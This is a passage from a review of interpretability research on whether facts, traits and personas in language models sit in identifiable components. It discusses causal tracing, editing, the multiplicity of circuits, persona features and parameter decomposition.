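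The researchers used causal tracing to find where the model holds a fact. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the city of the Space Needle, but only 0.1% after they add random noise to the words "Space Needle". They then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers must carry the information.

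To edit the fact, they changed one MLP matrix with a method called ROME, so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.80 scores 0.75.

If location mattered, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer that ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

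These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. In Hase and colleagues' tests, ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the weaker last layer, and little variation was left for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

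They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others add. They think tracing shows where information travels rather than where to intervene, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong. They also caution that the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

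Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, which is closer to a trait. They started from an earlier method that uses probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and adds a steering vector to each. With these simple vectors, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

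Then they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training the corresponding weights for all the heads. Editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probe.

A trained edit can add new information, as a learned mask can, so its success at a set of heads, whether random or chosen, doesn't show that those heads already held anything about truthfulness. The simple vectors add less, which makes their advantage at the chosen heads more interesting. But Wang and Veitch point out that the search and the vectors come from the same activations. Where the probe finds little difference between true and false answers, the vector will also be noisy.

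Some of the trait studies have the same overlap between search and edit. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, the neurons that score highest in the search also get the largest edits. Zhang and colleagues' freezing experiment on political leaning avoids this problem because freezing a neuron during fine-tuning adds nothing to it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can also return one of many subsets that would have worked. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such subsets in a network small enough to check completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons did.

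The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced that number, at least up to four functions. A language model is much larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it isn't obvious from this experiment how many explanations to expect in one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They learned a mask over the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, then a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the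 total. Both completed every sentence correctly, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 2%.

Researchers already knew that some attention heads act as backups when others fail. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits aren't backups, because all of them are present and active in the normal model. This is hard to establish with masks, since each circuit runs with about 96% of the connections set to zero. The test therefore shows what each circuit can do alone but doesn't measure how much the full model relies on it.

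Their results also suggest that the circuits share a small core. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and these 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Three connections gave 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, although they could for each of its two sentence patterns separately. Much of the difference between circuits may therefore be in connections that aren't essential. For persona masks, which keep far more of the network, the part shared by masks from several searches might be more informative than any one mask.

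Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did a similar test with short lists of neurons, which are closer to the trait studies. The questions had two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons did so for none.

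Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model and eight in another. The lists of neurons also worked on rephrased questions but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a weakness in random-neuron controls. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the chosen neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The preference depended on these neurons, but they held no detectable information about any particular capital.

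Trait neurons could have the same problem. The model may need the patriotism neurons that Hu and colleagues found to respond to any dilemma, although the researchers' comparison across twelve values makes this less likely. Researchers could check further by replacing the neurons' activations with those from dilemmas about equality. If support for patriotism still fell, the neurons would probably carry something specific to patriotism.

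A developer who makes a safety claim after deleting a model's power-seeking neurons needs to know whether other neurons can produce the same behaviour. This matters little to someone who only wants a less sycophantic model, because, as Méloux and colleagues note, an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour may be useful even if others would do equally well.

### Personas built on a shared Assistant

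In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared several personas with the ordinary assistant, rather than searching for one persona at a time. They had Gemma-3-4B-IT reply to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. The model also wrote stories about other characters. This produced 42,500 texts of 50 tokens each.

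The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at layers 9, 17 and 22 into features. They discarded features that appeared too rarely, were equally common in every setting, or depended on the wording of the prompt. They then steered with each remaining feature to see what it did:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
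| Present in the assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Affecting tone, such as "childlike" | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Introducing a subject, such as "teacher" | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The personas have more in common with the assistant in the early layers and become more distinct later, as features for tone and subject matter appear. But some of the assistant's habits remain active throughout. A feature in layer 17 that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and every persona, including the dog. A feature in layer 9 that makes the model describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 99% of the personas' replies. Most features of this kind were nearly absent from the stories.

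Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of assistant features and adds its own, while a story character lacks that core. They report the same main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

The contrast with stories is less certain than the overlap between personas. In the role-play texts, an upset user is talking to the model, so validating that person's feelings is a natural response for any character, but the stories have no such user. Having the model write a story in which one character comforts another would show whether the feature belongs to the assistant or to the situation. The filter also removed features that were equally common everywhere, so more features are probably shared than were counted.

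Two features in layer 9 also seem to switch the model into what the paper calls Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature was active in 8% of the assistant's replies, at least 90% of each persona's replies and every story the model wrote on request. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an assistant describing a character instead of speaking as that character. The mode sometimes appeared without any role-play prompt, most often when users expressed stress or anger, and the assistant could then become theatrical.

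This fits poorly with the idea that each persona has its own module. The dog and the teacher share much of the same machinery, which is consistent with how little Ye and colleagues' masks for opposite types differ. Smaller components, such as a feature for childlike speech, are better candidates for modules. Nearly all the tone features also had a consistent effect when the researchers applied them to the ordinary assistant, so they pass at least part of the reuse test. But each feature is a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers didn't identify the weights that produce it.

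*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes role-play as a three-stage process. The model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. Characters drift back towards the default helpful assistant when the intention is present but too weak to override it. Strengthening the character signal while the model writes made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

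If the same three stages handle every character, they would form a module for role-play in general, and the individual character would be information passing through it. Kim and colleagues' masks might then preserve this general module. Researchers could test this by using one set of characters to find the parts that carry out one stage, disabling those parts, and checking whether the model also stops playing other characters.

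### Splitting the weights without naming a trait

Unlike the searches for trait neurons, which all start from a trait the researcher has chosen, parameter decomposition starts from the weights and aims to split them into parts that the network uses separately. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each part be as simple as possible.

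Their method was expensive because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank 1:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, like a rank-1 adapter. A later step can group subcomponents that tend to be active together, perhaps across several layers.

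A small example shows what this can find that a mask can't:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network only receives inputs like (3, 3) and (3, −3). The first subcomponent turns (3, −3) into (0, 0), and the second does the same to (3, 3), so the network needs only one subcomponent for each input. It therefore has two separate mechanisms, but each uses both non-zero weights. Deleting either weight damages both mechanisms, so no mask over individual weights could separate them.

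This also makes the distinction between subsets and directions less sharp, because a subcomponent is a specific part of the weights that can be removed, yet it can involve every entry of the matrix.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 and found subcomponents for topics such as golf and basketball. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, are needed at each position in a text. According to Goodfire, the company where the three work, many of the subcomponents are active in a consistent grammatical or semantic context.

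None of these groups appears to have reported a subcomponent for a personality, a value or a habit such as flattery. One likely reason is that the four-layer model and GPT-2 were trained only to continue text, so they have no assistant persona to find. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which are large enough for experiments on traits. Researchers could decompose a chat model of that size, record which components matter for flattering answers but not for honest ones, and remove them. Because the decomposition never uses the label "sycophancy", finding a compact group of components this way would be much better evidence of a module than finding one by searching for sycophancy directly.

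### How the masks and neurons do on the tests

| | Removal | Reuse | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona masks, Ye and colleagues | No direct test | Opposite types have nearly the same mask | Two pruning rules gave noticeably different masks |
| Learned masks, Kim and colleagues | No direct test | Work on new questions, with the description in the prompt | No comparison of one persona's neurons between runs |
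| Big Five neurons, Deng and colleagues | No test of removal alone, and edits can harm mathematics | Lists vary by topic | List lengths differ thirtyfold from Zheng and colleagues' |
| Chinese value neurons, Hu and colleagues | Support for the value usually falls, other abilities unknown | Work on new dilemmas from the same generator | No comparison |
| Political neurons, Zhang and colleagues | Freezing them cuts the spread of a new leaning by a third | Mostly the same list for six topics | No comparison |
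| Sycophancy neurons, Liu and colleagues | Corrections of false premises stop, other abilities unknown | Work on a second set of questions | No comparison |

The political neurons come closest to passing the first two tests, although the selection rule may explain why their list is so stable. Removing the sycophancy neurons has a larger effect, but it may change only how an answer opens.

Agreement is the least explored of the three tests, but it would be easy to check for the Big Five because Deng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If Zheng and colleagues' 1,424 neurons for a trait were a random sample of the model's neurons, about 135 of them would be among the roughly 43,000 on Deng and colleagues' lists. An overlap of 1,000 would show that most of the shorter list is contained in the longer one.

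Even that would only show that two similar methods agree, since both compare a model's activations under descriptions of opposite personalities. A stricter comparison would use the neurons most involved in the components that a parameter decomposition finds.
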